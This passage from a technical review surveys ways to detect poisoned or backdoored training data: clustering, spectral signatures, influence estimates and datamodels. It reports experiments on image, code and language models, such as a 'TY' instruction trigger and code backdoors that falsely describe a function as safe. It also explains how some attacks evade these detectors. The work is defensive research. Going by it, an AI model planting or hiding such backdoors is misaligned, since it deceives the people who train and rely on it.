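- On MNIST, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, and each poisoned digit took the label of the next digit up. With 10% poison, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned images 99.97% of the time. Clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%.
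- On LISA, a set of traffic signs cut from driving videos, the poison was stop signs with a yellow-note sticker and the label "speed limit". The clusters were 100% accurate with 15% and with 33% poison. Chen and colleagues couldn't get the backdoor to work at all with 10% or less.
- On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added an invented signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Accuracy was again 100%, with 10% poison.

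The method also worked on classes that combined several digits or kinds of sign. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to where the poison comes from. A stop sign with a sticker still looks like a stop sign, and the network has to separate stop signs from speed limit signs to classify clean images, so the representations of stop signs mislabelled as speed limits end up away from those of real speed limit signs. This explanation doesn't apply to clean-label poison. A stamped deer image comes from the deer class, so no other class pulls its representation away.

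Their proposed repair also works on the labels, so it would fix the volunteer's mistake just as well. Because the new model usually assigns mislabelled examples to the class they came from, a defender can relabel them and continue training. On an MNIST model with 33% poison, this took 14 passes through the repaired examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Test error over clean and poisoned data fell from over 30% to at most 1.6% for every digit.

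### SCAn and SPECTRE

Attackers soon found ways to make poisoned and clean representations harder to separate. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that conventional poison stands out because the trigger dominates its representation. The paper weakened that dominance with a targeted attack, whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class. Besides the mislabelled images, the attacker adds *cover images*, which come from other classes and contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with the content of the image, so the representations of poisoned images mix with those of clean ones.

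Tang and colleagues tested activation clustering on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, training 1,376 backdoored models for each kind of attack. They used silhouette scores to judge the clusters and tuned the method to catch 95% of the poisoned classes. At that setting, it flagged none of the clean classes under conventional poisoning but 77.5% of the clean classes under the targeted attack.

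Their alternative, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, uses information from all the classes at once. It treats each representation as a sum of two parts:

representation = identity of the class + variation of the individual image.

SCAn assumes that an image's representation can be split into an identity and a variation, and that the variation has the same distribution in every clean class. In face recognition, the identity would be the person and the variation a smile or a turn of the head. SCAn learns the distribution of the variation from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether two identities explain the representations much better than one. It flags a class whose result is far above the median across classes.

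Against the targeted attack on GTSRB, SCAn caught 95% of the poisoned classes while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for this test, and in another a clean set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough. However, SCAn relies on comparing classes, and with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss poisoned classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

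For the wildlife data, the doubtful assumption is that all classes share the same variation, since no other class has a batch like the trail camera's. Two "identities", deer at the salt lick and deer everywhere else, may well describe the deer class better than one. SCAn would then report the class as contaminated. If every class had a batch from its own camera, the median would rise and the deer class might pass, even though its images had not changed.

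*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) also uses spectral signatures, but rescales the data before measuring them. It first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples using robust statistics, methods whose estimates a minority of corrupted points can't shift far. It then *whitens* the data, rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose clean deer have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because of their backgrounds, and a variance of 1 in a second direction. The poison makes up 5% of the class and lies 5 units from the clean samples in the second direction. It adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.2, to the variance there, bringing the total to 2.2. The original method would pick the direction with variance 100 and miss the poison. After whitening, the clean variance is 1 in both directions,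 so the second direction has the larger total and the poison stands out.

Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE removes the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, including cases where earlier methods could not detect the poison. It depends on the clean majority being regular enough for the robust estimates to describe. Whitening also amplifies every small group that differs from that majority in a direction where the majority varies little, so a trail-camera batch that the original method overlooked could stand out. This greater sensitivity can make it harder for a defender to separate harmless subsets from poison.

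Clean-label poison can also blend in. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly change the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph of the target class so that a network represents it much as it would a picture from another class with the trigger on it. The trigger never appears in the training data. Across ten pairs of ImageNet classes, classifiers trained on this poison correctly classified only 44% of triggered test images on average, compared with 99% for clean classifiers.

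Saha and colleagues then made detection easier for spectral signatures by specifying which class was poisoned. That class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the method removed the 135 with the highest scores. It caught no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so in most pairs the method did worse than chance. Detection was probably harder because the victim retrained only the network's last layer, so the earlier layers could not amplify the poison's signal in the way Tran and colleagues describe.

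### Code models in 2025

Researchers still use these methods after several years, including on language models that read and write code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write a short description of a Python function. The poisoned functions worked as before but contained a trigger, and all had the same false description, which presented the function as safe. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

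Later work on code had already used the top ten singular vectors instead of one, but still removed 1.5 times the expected amount of poison. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 configurations that varied the number of vectors, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the representations. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining, for the default and for the best configuration they found.

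| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change in every function | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Change generated partly at random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Change adapted to each function | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues judge the default to be suboptimal in six of the nine cases, though the attack success rates differ in only five. The improvements are large, but they chose the best configuration by testing each retrained model with the trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. They also found no configuration that works in every case. With 1% poison, using ten or more vectors cut the average attack success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poison, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the averages were above 75% either way. A defender would therefore need to know roughly how much poison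 there is before choosing the number of vectors.

Finding most of the poisoned samples was often not enough to stop the attack, and recall correlated only weakly with how well the defense worked. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide, but it had to be extremely high. In a follow-up with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, less than 0.1% of the data left after cleaning was poisoned, yet the trigger that made the same change in every function still worked 100% of the time.

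When the representations came from CodeBERT, an older code model, the method tended to miss poison in longer functions, while with CodeT5, another older model, it tended to miss poison in shorter ones. An outlier score can therefore depend on a program's length as well as its trigger, and groups of clean programs may also share a similar length.

### Training trajectories in 2025

Telltale, another 2025 method, uses each training example's loss trajectory instead of a representation of the input. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues build this trajectory by recording the example's loss after every pass through the data. Almost any training task has a loss, so the method can handle sound, text and numerical predictions as well as image classification.

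The raw trajectories of clean and poisoned examples overlap heavily. Telltale first discards the part of each trajectory from before the network has settled, because the difference is clearer afterwards. A small neural network compresses what remains, and a Fourier transform rewrites it as a combination of regular oscillations, each with a size and a phase. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and treats isolated ones as outliers. Unlike 2-means, which always splits data in two, DBSCAN can keep a dataset in a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues substituted 2-means, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

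On CIFAR-10 with four kinds of dirty-label poison, Telltale found between 97% and 99.9% of the poisoned images and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It needed no trusted data and no estimate of the amount of poison, whereas spectral signatures and SPECTRE need the defender to supply that estimate to set their cutoffs. Telltale also found 95% of the poison from a newer attack, with a false positive rate of 1.97%. That attack mixes poison into the clean representations and had already evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE.

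Telltale also detected clean-label poison. The Narcissus attack needs to alter only 0.05% of CIFAR-10, or 25 images, without changing any labels. Telltale found 24 of them (96%) but wrongly flagged 0.61% of the clean data, or about 305 images. Its precision was therefore only around 7%, close to the ceiling calculated earlier for spectral signatures, although that calculation was for ten times as many poisoned images.

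The paper's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false positive rate and 95.52% as the lowest detection rate in any test. The full results are slightly worse. Besides the 1.97% above, Telltale flagged 1.24% of CIFAR-10 (about 620 images) when it contained no poison, and it found 94.65% of the poison in a set of spoken digits.

Gao and colleagues examined some of Telltale's errors and found that, in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. Most of the poisoned images that Telltale missed had failed to make the network assign them to the attacker's class. So the method responds to how the network learns an example, and a clean image that is hard to learn can resemble poison.

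Gao and colleagues did not test a natural subset like the trail camera's, but one of their experiments comes close. They added 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, along with 1,000 cover images that had the same trigger but correct labels. Telltale flagged 97% of the poisoned images and 0.31% of the benign ones, or roughly 150. Gao and colleagues give no separate figure for the cover images. If they counted them as benign, Telltale left at least 85% of them unflagged, even though they carried the trigger. That would mean it can distinguish wrongly labelled images from correctly labelled ones with the same pattern, but not that it can distinguish planted images from natural ones, since the attacker planted both groups.

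## Planted-poison experiments with influence estimates

Spectral signatures and activation clustering search the training set for unusual groups, whether or not the model has made a bad prediction. Influence estimates start from one bad prediction. If the model labels a stamped photograph of a horse "deer", they estimate how much each training example contributed to that answer. An investigator has to find such a prediction first, but then has a specific behavior to explain.

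### The classical influence function

The influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of deleting each training sample. Measuring these effects directly for 50,000 photographs would take 50,000 training runs, one for each deletion. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) trace the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and credit Koh and Liang with making it practical for deep learning in 2017.

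Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss L over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

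Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a test input:

influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last factor, the training example's gradient, gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Multiplying by the test gradient converts that change into a change in the test loss.

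To explain a wrong answer, the investigator computes the test loss with the wrong label, so z_test is the stamped horse labelled "deer". A negative score then means more weight on z would make "deer" more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Suppose a model has one parameter, H is 2, the training gradient is −3 and the test gradient is −1. The score is −1.5, so with 1,000 training examples, removing z should raise the loss on "deer" by 0.0015. Scores add, so removing 250 examples with the same score should raise the loss by 0.375.

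The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Researchers rarely train neural networks that far, and the loss may curve downward in some directions. They therefore replace H with an approximation that has no downward curvature and add a small constant, called damping, so that the inverse exists. The Hessian's size is also a problem, since a model with a million parameters has one with a trillion entries. LiSSA approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient through many small random steps. EK-FAC, used in several experiments below, approximates each layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices.

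### TracIn and TRAK

TracIn estimates an example's influence from the actual training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that its ideal form adds up how much the loss on the bad prediction falls each time training updates the model on example z. In practice, it approximates each fall as the learning rate times the dot product of two loss gradients, one for z and one for the bad prediction. The dot product is positive when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, so a positive score here means the example supports the bad prediction.

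A variant called TracInCP saves the model at several checkpoints and scores every example at each one:

score = Σ over checkpoints (η/b) ∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test),

where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. This removes an oddity of the original. If the training set contains two copies of the same photograph, TracIn can score them very differently because training used them at different moments, while TracInCP gives them equal scores.

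TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. It compresses these long vectors by random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products, and calculates influence in the smaller space. It needs only a few checkpoints, which makes it usable on large models.

### Three choices behind every score

These methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers usually blame approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods often estimate different quantities. They define influence as the average of

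B(changed model) − B(original model),

where B is a number that measures the behavior. The value depends on the choice of B, on the change made to the training data, and on the process assumed to turn that change into a new model.

| Method | Behavior measured | Change to the data | Training assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Tiny extra weight on z | Settling at a nearby minimum |
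| TracIn | Loss on the query | Extra weight on z | Steps along the original run |
| Leave-one-out | Any behavior on the query | Remove z | Full retraining |
| Representation similarity | Model's output on the query | A standard push that ignores z's label | One step on the last layer |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a label before converting scores into probabilities. A training example can make "deer" more likely by raising the deer logit or by lowering the horse logit. The loss reflects both effects, but the deer logit reflects only the first.

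Li and colleagues measured how much such choices matter using logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. This model has a single best solution, so they could calculate the effects with very little error. They compared rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the loss with the logit gave a τ of 0.408, so the two rankings disagreed on about 30% of pairs. Replacing a single training step with the inverse-Hessian response gave 0.043, so those rankings were almost unrelated. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar figures, 0.501 and 0.058.

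The choice of behavior also determined which planted errors the methods found in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with written explanations. They gave wrong answers to 500 of the questions and swapped in explanations from other questions for another 500. They scored the methods by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision as the user moves down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of planted examples, here 0.1.

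For the wrong answers, measuring the answer itself gave AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while measuring the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, barely better than chance. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. One gradient method scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with an answer-based measure.

No measure suits every method. When Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set, replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. An investigator who presents a ranking as evidence therefore has to say which behavior, change and training process it assumes.

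### Why confident examples score too low

Older estimators often miss poison because it works so well. Hammoudeh and Lowd show this with a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane, so the planted zeros were clearly responsible. Yet the influence function's AUPRC for finding them was only 0.029, compared with about 0.015 for a random ranking. TracIn scored 0.140 and TracInCP 0.309.

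The cause lies in the training gradient, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

(change in loss per change in output) × (change in output per change in parameters).

For the standard classification loss, the first factor shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident in an example's label. The factor for that label's logit has size 0.4 when the label's probability is 0.6 and 0.001 when it is 0.999, which makes the score 400 times smaller if everything else is equal. The zeros were easy to learn, and their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, so an ambiguous frog could outrank them.

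A low score is partly right for a single example, since deleting one zero would change little while the other 149 teach the same rule. But the investigator wants to find the whole group, and each member looks unimportant because the group teaches the rule so well.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, *renormalization*, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Applying it to TracInCP gives a weighted sum of cosine similarities across training, which they call GAS. In the test with the zeros, renormalization raised the influence function's AUPRC to 0.215 and TracIn's to 0.617, and GAS reached 0.977.

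They then tested GAS on four published attacks. For each attack, they chose a prediction it had changed, then repeatedly removed the training examples with abnormally high scores and retrained the model until it stopped giving the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Share planted | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise before spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Altered pixels or added noise in photographs | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
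| Reworded film-review sentences | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label photographs aimed at one test image | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the film-review attack, the procedure found nearly all of the 50 planted sentences and removed only about a dozen of the 67,349 clean ones. The procedure is far more precise than the class-by-class searches in the previous section, partly because the investigator already has a bad prediction to trace.

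The procedure removes training examples until the attack fails on the chosen prediction, so the effect of the removal on other inputs is better evidence. Removing the examples behind one bad prediction cut the speech attack's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%, and the photograph attack's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to look for attacked predictions. The scores of the training examples roughly follow a bell curve on an ordinary input, but on an attacked one the scores of the poisoned examples form a separate lump at the high end. Ranking test inputs by the size of this upper tail picked out the attacked ones almost perfectly in three of the four attacks. The trail camera's photographs could form such a lump too, if the model relies on their stamp. Renormalization also improved the rankings on unpoisoned photographs, where removing the highest-ranked examples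 changed the model's prediction more often than with the original scores.

### Removing one example or many

Influence functions also tend to underestimate effects because they use the Hessian of the full training set, even though removing an example changes the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, instead calculate each score with the Hessian that remains once the example is gone. In logistic regression, this means multiplying the old estimate by

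1 / (1 − h),

where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself supplies. A leverage of 0.02 raises the estimate by 2%, and a leverage of 0.8 multiplies it by five. High leverage is common when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regression models on images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and compared the predicted effects of the removals with the actual effects after retraining. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects in almost every case, while the classical ones were usually too small.

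For the poison test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test photograph of an automobile to the training set with the label "truck", then estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that photograph. Over many photographs, the rescaled estimates were again much closer to the actual change. This is the simplest kind of poison, a single mislabelled copy of the test photograph with no trigger, and they don't expect their method to be a secure general defense.

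Rescaling may help less with a trigger that many examples share. Suppose the 250 stamped photographs equally supply all the curvature in the direction of the stamp. Each then has a leverage of about 1/250, so rescaling raises its score by only 0.4%. Deleting all 250 would remove that curvature, but the sum of 250 single-example estimates doesn't account for this. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate stays close to a more exact calculation when different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. For the stamped photographs, their theorem would cover the removal of at most about half.

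### Δ-Influence: changing the question and watching the scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, a different team from the one behind the three-part framework, start from a single bad prediction and alter it to see which scores fall:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example on the bad prediction, using EK-FAC.
2. Make several altered copies of the query. Each copy gets a random new label and an ordinary image transformation, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of color.
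3. Estimate every example's influence on each copy and subtract its original score.
4. Flag an example if its score falls past a cutoff on nearly all the copies.
5. Remove the flagged examples and retrain.

The stamped horse labelled "deer" shares a stamp and a label with the relabelling attacker's photographs. When the label changes to "fox", those photographs no longer support it, and their influence drops sharply. A clean photograph's score may also fall on some copies, but rarely on nearly all of them.

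In one test, Li and colleagues poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with a corner patch and a wrong label. The counts in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Poison found | Precision | Images flagged, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 93.6% | 1.9% | 24,600 |
| Activation clustering | 94.9% | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| EK-FAC | 67.1% | 2.8% | 12,000 |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% | 3.6% | 12,300 |
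| Δ-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,800 |

TRAK's high recall means little because it flagged about half the dataset. Δ-Influence flagged far fewer images, but more than four out of five were still clean, so it is poor at identifying which images are poisoned. Retraining without the flagged images still worked well as a repair, bringing the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases (three attacks, each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The next best methods did so in three.

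The new labels contribute more to recall, and the transformed images more to precision. With new labels alone, the method still found 97.5% of the patch poison, but its precision dropped to 4.0%. With transformed images alone, precision was 14.4%, but the method found only 68.9% of the poison. Using more bad predictions also improves precision. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, precision against a patch attack was 49.0% with one affected image and 66.7% with five, while ten added almost nothing. Part of the gap between Imagenette and CIFAR-10 is due to the amount of poison, which was 10% on Imagenette and 1% on CIFAR-10.

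Results for Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single test image, show that a planted example does not necessarily contribute to the attack. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the 500 planted images, yet retraining without the images it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 80.6% it had missed, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few planted images caused nearly all the effect.

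The comparison is imperfect because the flagged set also contained clean images, some of which may have helped the attack. At the reported precision of 3.3%, it held about 97 planted images and 2,800 clean ones, while the second set contained only planted images. Removing only the 97 planted images would have been a fairer test. Even so, the attack clearly did not need the 403 missed images, so counting them as failures penalizes an influence method for correctly estimating their influence.

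Li and colleagues consider it unreliable to trace from a planted image that has already been found, instead of from a bad prediction, because poisoned examples depend less on one another than the bad prediction depends on all of them together. In the same attack on CIFAR-10, tracing from a planted image found 8.4% of the poison and left the attack success rate at 100%, although it worked on CIFAR-100.

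### Uncertainty and simple similarity

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without them. An ordinary network gives one output and no measure of uncertainty, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each output a mean and a variance. The score, called InfoLoss, is

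½ ln(variance without the set / variance with all the data).

If removing some examples quadruples the variance, the score is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. Once the network has been trained, the variance in this model doesn't depend on the training labels, so the score doesn't either.

Tailor and colleagues tested the method with a different 3×3 trigger for each CIFAR-10 class. They poisoned 50 images per class, 1% of the training set in total, by adding the trigger and changing the label to the next class. For each of 100 triggered test images, they counted how many of the 50 matching poisoned images appeared in the method's top 50.

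InfoLoss found all of the poisoned images. EK-FAC found 5.8%, or about three, and TRAK found 0.9%. Random selection found 1.1%, which suggests that the search covered only the roughly 5,000 images with one label. EK-FAC often ranked one poisoned image at or near the top, but it ranked few others highly.

The most telling result in this test is that a baseline comparing learned representations by cosine similarity, with no influence calculation, found 98.5% of the poison. Images with the same trigger evidently had very similar representations in this network, so a method needed little more than a similarity measure to find them. InfoLoss's near-perfect score shows that it works here, but the test was too easy to show much of an advantage over such a simple baseline.

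Influence estimates can outperform representations on harder attacks. In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address attacks that mix poisoned and clean representations by applying existing detection methods to each example's influence on the model's parameters. Over eight attacks and three datasets, the average attack success rate after defense was 3.8%, compared with 47.2% when the methods used representations. This is compatible with the result from Tailor and colleagues because they used a conventional patch and compared each example with one query, while Liu and colleagues looked for groups among the examples.

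### Language models

Triggers in text have been especially hard for gradient methods. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, an earlier paper from the team behind the three-part framework, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 instructions. They poisoned 5% of these by putting "TY" in front of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. The trigger then worked on more than 99% of new instructions in every model.

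Six gradient methods, including influence functions and TracIn, ranked the training examples for each bad response. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.05. The six methods scored between 0.04 and 0.11, and most were no better than random.

The paper's own method, representation gradient tracing, gives each example a signature with two parts. The first is the model's representation at the last token of the instruction, which summarizes the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which indicates how that representation would have to change to produce the response. The method ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad response. Its AUPRC was 1.000 on all three models.

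The gradient methods did better on other planted data than on the "TY" trigger. When Li and colleagues added 250 harmful examples to 4,750 clean ones, LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity, scored between 0.59 and 0.73. In a test with false statements about silver, classical influence functions scored between 0.52 and 0.66. Li and colleagues attribute the failure on the "TY" trigger to how closely the poisoned instructions resembled the clean ones.

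They also found that short responses produce longer gradients, which distorts any ranking that uses gradient length. Gradient length can't fully explain the low scores, because LESS doesn't use it and still scored at most 0.113 on the trigger. The usual loss may also contribute, because it averages over every token of the response, which can dilute the part that the trigger controls, whereas the signature uses only the first token.

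The team's later experiments with science questions fit this explanation. Plain representation similarity scored 0.100 on the wrong answers, the same as chance. Adding information about both the training response and the behavior under investigation raised the score to 0.984, although neither was enough alone.

### When every carrier is poison

A simple text search would have matched the perfect score on the "TY" trigger. Only the 250 poisoned instructions began with "TY", so searching for that prefix would have found all of them with no false positives and without a model. Tailor and colleagues' patches and the corner patch in the Δ-Influence tests also appeared only in poisoned examples, so finding the trigger was enough to find the poison.

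Suppose the instruction data had also contained 250 honest requests from a company that starts its messages with "TY", all with ordinary responses. A method that recognizes only the prefix would rank all 500 samples with the prefix at the top in no particular order, so about half of those it flagged would be innocent. A method that also uses the response might rank the poisoned ones first. Both methods would have scored 1.000 in the actual experiment, so we can't tell from the score which kind representation gradient tracing is. Its signature includes information about the response, so it might be able to separate the poisoned samples from the honest ones. InfoLoss uses less information because its formula ignores training labels. It can separate mislabelled samples with the trigger from correctly labelled ones only if the network represents them differently.

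Attacks such as Witches' Brew have no visible trigger to search for, but those experiments also lack a harmless comparison group. The researchers planted the examples that changed the prediction and didn't add harmless ones that pushed it in the same direction. An experiment that tests whether a method can separate poison from similar harmless data needs harmless examples with the same trigger, as in the conditional-trigger experiment that Li and colleagues ran in 2026.

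## Planted-poison experiments with datamodels

Influence estimates trace a bad prediction back to training examples. A defender who only suspects that a training set is poisoned has no such prediction, so Khaddaj and colleagues instead look for poison by finding examples that help the model learn one another. For a model trained without the relabelling attacker's other photographs, a stamped horse labelled "deer" is just a mislabelled example, but each stamped photograph added to the training set makes that label easier to predict.

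Sun, Li and colleagues had used the same idea two years earlier in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021). They used influence functions to estimate the influence of every training example on every other, treated these estimates as link strengths in a network, and searched for the group of examples with the highest average link strength. They had to fix the group's size in advance, because otherwise the best group would always be the most strongly linked pair. Khaddaj and colleagues replace the influence functions with measurements from retraining and prove when such a search should succeed.

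### Feature strength

In their definition, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has a stamp in the corner". Call the training examples in its support its carriers. To see how much carriers help one another, train many models on random subsets of the training set and sort the models by k, the number of carriers in each subset. The *output function* is the average result on carriers the model did not train on:

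g(k) = average of f(z; S′) over carriers z and subsets S′ that contain exactly k carriers and leave out z.

Here f is the margin, the logit for the label z has in the training file minus the highest logit for any other label. It is positive when the model predicts the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. *Feature strength* is the gain from one more carrier:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose four photographs of horses have a stamp and the label "deer". The average margin on one of them is −6 when the subset contains none of the other three, −5 with one, −1 with two and 1 with all three, so the strengths are 1, 4 and 2. The model answers "deer" only when all three are present, but adding the second raises the margin most.

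Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images and gave those images a single label. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily as the training subsets included more of them, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

The central assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature of its size. If p training samples carry the trigger and each random subset contains a fraction α of the training set, a typical subset has αp carriers. The assumption requires that, at αp carriers, the trigger be stronger than every other feature with p carriers in the training set by at least some gap δ.

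They give two reasons. First, a successful attack has to be strong at some point on the curve g. Without poison the model shouldn't respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. With all the poison it does, so g(p) is high, and the curve must climb in between. Second, if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and a defense would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead.

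Both reasons are incomplete. A curve that climbs somewhere between 0 and p may not be climbing at αp, and in one of their eight experiments it wasn't. The second argument assumes that a strong feature makes a good trigger, but strength measures how much training images with the feature help the model classify other images with it, not the effect of adding the feature to a picture of something else. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a few more pictures of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it, but an attacker can't add a breed to a picture of a horse. A natural feature could therefore be useless as a trigger and still outrank the poison.

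### Datamodels

Calculating strength directly requires a list of carriers, which is what the defender is trying to find. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, supply a measurement that covers every possible group at once. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a network's output on one input z from which training examples were included:

predicted margin on z = constant + sum of the weights of the included examples.

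To fit the weights, they train many networks on random subsets, record each network's margin on z, and run LASSO. LASSO is a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They reuse the same networks for every z, but when z is itself a training example, they fit the weights using only the networks that were not trained on it.

A linear formula captures the training of a neural network well, although Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little justification for expecting it to. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks per subset. They also removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several deliberate ways, and the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. The second test is more relevant to poison because a defender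 also chooses which group to remove.

The size of the random subsets affects which groups the weights reveal. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar planes, so leaving out any one of them changes nothing and each gets little weight, even if together they matter a lot. Smaller subsets can contain too few such planes, and the regression then spreads the effect of the shortage over the whole group. The best subset size for revealing a group therefore decreases as the group gets larger.

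The same reasoning applies to a trigger. If 2,500 training images carry it, a random half of the data contains about 1,250 of them, and 95% of such halves contain between roughly 1,200 and 1,300. A datamodel fitted to these halves can estimate the effect of adding one more triggered image when about 1,250 are already present, but the halves provide no information about the effect of the first few hundred.

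### From weights to suspects

Khaddaj and colleagues prove a lemma that converts datamodel weights into the strength of any feature at αp:

strength ≈ average weight of carriers in one another's datamodels − average weight of all other examples in those datamodels.

The subtraction is needed because the subsets all have the same size, so a subset with one more carrier has one fewer non-carrier. Across all such subsets, the extra carrier raises each carrier's chance of inclusion by 1/p and lowers each non-carrier's chance by 1/(n − p), where n is the size of the training set. The approximation is off by at most a constant times ε^½ n^¼, where ε bounds the datamodels' mean squared error.

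In an invented example, the 250 stamped photographs have an average weight of 0.03 in one another's datamodels, and the other 49,750 photographs have an average weight of 0.0001. The stamp's strength is 0.03 − 0.0001 = 0.0299. If 250 photographs of deer in snow have an average weight of 0.02 in one another's datamodels and everything else is the same, the strength of snow is 0.0199, so the stamp ranks higher.

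The weights form a table with a row and a column for each training example. Choosing 250 examples selects a block, or submatrix, made up of their rows and columns. The strongest feature of that size corresponds to the block with the largest sum, after correcting for the total weight in its columns. The corrected sums are about 1,859 for the stamp, 1,238 for snow, and zero for 250 photographs whose datamodels give every example a weight of 0.0001. By a second lemma, if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin relative to the datamodels' error, the block with the largest corrected sum consists of exactly the examples that carry the trigger.

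Finding this block exactly is impractical. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The defender also doesn't know p. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a greedy search:

1. Pick a group size k and a random group of that size.
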